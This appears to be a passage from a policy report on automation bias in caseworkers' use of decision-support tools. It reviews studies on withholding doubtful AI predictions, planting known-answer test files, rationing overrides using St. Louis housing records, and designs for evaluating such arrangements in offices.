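A tool could withhold a doubtful recommendation instead of warning about it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 American clinicians, who treated hypothetical patients based on real ones with breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and the AI system gave a separate prediction for each condition. For some clinicians, the system replaced its wrong predictions with a message that it deferred to them.

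The table shows the clinicians' decisions about the conditions for which the system would have withheld its prediction.

| | No AI system | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct decisions** | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| **Needed treatments missed** | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| **Unneeded treatments given** | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without the system. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had used similar tools before largely avoided this problem, though the comparison was exploratory. A caseworker who sees no fraud score might similarly assume, wrongly, that the claim is safe, and the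 mistake would be far more serious with a tool that predicts violence.

The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. A real tool would have to estimate which predictions are likely to be wrong, so it would show some wrong ones.

Withholding advice can also change how people respond to the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 online participants eight personal-finance decisions. One group always received advice from an AI system. The researchers told the other group that the system would advise only when it rated its input as beneficial, but they withheld its advice on two decisions they had picked at random.

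On the last two decisions, both groups received advice. Among people who rated themselves as financially expert, 53.3% of those with the selective system followed its advice, compared with 38.2% of those who had always received advice. The experts with the selective system also reported about 20% less mental effort. Among everyone else, acceptance was 5.3 percentage points lower with the selective system, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced caseworkers might therefore pay more attention to a tool that interrupts them less often. All the advice in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment was correct, so their results can't show whether selective advice also makes experts more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

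### Test cases with known answers

An office can also test how well its caseworkers catch errors. It would mix files whose correct answers it knows in with the real ones, give some of them a deliberately wrong recommendation, and count how many of those recommendations the caseworkers override.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of this kind, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An agreement rate would not have shown how much less the very experienced group relied on the suggestions.

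The Los Angeles study of food-assistance questions used the same method to test working caseworkers, but outside their daily work. An office with 20 caseworkers could give each one five test files a month, about half with a wrong recommendation. At 25 minutes a file, this would take just over 1% of their working time. After three months, the office would have tested staff on about 150 wrong recommendations and could estimate the share they catch to within about 8 percentage points.

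Staff should know that test files exist and should see the answers soon after completing them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied less on a bad assistant once they had seen the correct answers. The files should be invented or long closed, so that a planted error can't affect anyone's income. However, staff can't phone an invented claimant, so the test would miss the skill that Amis used in Hale's case unless a colleague played the claimant.

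### Rationing overrides

An office worried about bad overrides could limit each caseworker to a fixed number. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how a caseworker should use them. In the model, two households compete for each available place. The standard rule gives the place to the household in greater need, but the caseworker can override it if the other household would benefit more.

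Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the most welfare she can expect to achieve with *t* decisions and *k* overrides left. With *t* decisions left, including the current one, she should override only if the gain is at least

*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)

Suppose a caseworker has two decisions to make but can override the model's advice only once. In each decision, overriding has a 50% chance of gaining nothing, a 25% chance of gaining 2 and a 25% chance of gaining 10. Saving the override for the second decision has an expected value of 3, so she should use it in the first decision for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. Her expected total gain is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, compared with 6 if she could override both times.

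Multiplying every gain by 100 would also multiply the threshold by 100, so she would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of decisions and overrides under their assumptions. Her choices depend instead on how the gains are distributed. If a few cases offer much larger gains than the rest, she should save her overrides for them, but she has less reason to wait if the gains are all fairly similar.

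Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelters or scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers used their own judgement and had no formula to override, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict the usual placement for each household and counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

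Overrides varied with the space available. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would put a household in a shelter against the usual pattern were 19% lower. The odds of an unusual placement in transitional housing were 10% higher, although that result was only marginally significant. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and were highest early in the financial year.

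These patterns are consistent with caseworkers rationing their discretion, but other explanations are possible. For example, households that have waited over a weekend may arrive on Monday in a worse state, and Pokharel and colleagues say their data can't distinguish this from rationing. The caseworkers had no quota, so the records don't show what would happen if an agency imposed one.

In the model, a limit on overrides can only do harm, because the caseworker always knows how much an override would gain. Real caseworkers make mistakes, and a limit might help by making them choose which overrides to make. The caseworker in an earlier example, whose 100 overrides did more harm than good, would have improved on the tool if a limit had led her to make only the 20 that rested on documents.

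But once Amis had used up her budget, it would block good overrides as well as bad ones. If Hale's claim arrived on the 29th and she had no overrides left, he would lose his benefit because she had used them on other people's claims. A data fault could use up her whole budget in a morning. Rationing makes more sense for housing, where giving a place to one household denies it to another, than for a benefit that everyone who qualifies is entitled to.

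A better limit would apply to the grounds for an override rather than the number of overrides. If blind audits showed that overrides based on impressions were usually wrong, the office could tell staff to look for a document or make a phone call before making one. Amis could still make as many documented overrides as her cases required.

### How much has been tested on caseworkers

| Arrangement | Closest evidence |
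|---|---|
| **Removing agreement from appraisals, auditing blind, protecting good-faith departures** | Mostly reasoning, with laboratory support for accountability for accuracy |
| **Equal steps for agreeing and departing** | An experiment on an annotation task |
| **Protected review time** | Reasoning, and experiments with time pressure |
| **Deciding before seeing advice** | Trials with physicians and volunteers; Colorado child-welfare teams used it, but without a comparison |
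| **Explanations and warnings** | Trials with clinicians and volunteers |
| **Withholding doubtful advice** | Experiments with clinicians and volunteers |
| **Known-answer cases** | Separate tests of radiologists and Los Angeles caseworkers |
| **A budget of overrides** | A mathematical model and St. Louis placement records, with no quota in force |

Laboratory results may exaggerate how readily caseworkers defer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies with clear automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. But those experts did not necessarily face a target or a supervisor who counted overrides, so the comparison doesn't show that caseworkers are unlikely to defer.

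An agency could test an arrangement in its own offices by randomly showing or hiding the software's recommendation for each file and comparing the two sets of decisions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) shows that this comparison is biased if people defer more as they get used to a tool, and that the bias grows the longer the experiment runs. A caseworker who sees advice on half of her files has less time to form the habit of deferring than one who sees it on all of them.

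Assigning whole offices at random is safer. An agency with 20 offices could introduce decide-first screens in 10 of them for six months and then audit 200 files from each of the 20 without showing reviewers the recommendations. If the screens reduced wrong decisions from 7% to 5%, an audit of that size would probably detect the difference, unless the offices differed greatly to begin with. At 25 minutes a file, the audit would take one reviewer about a year.
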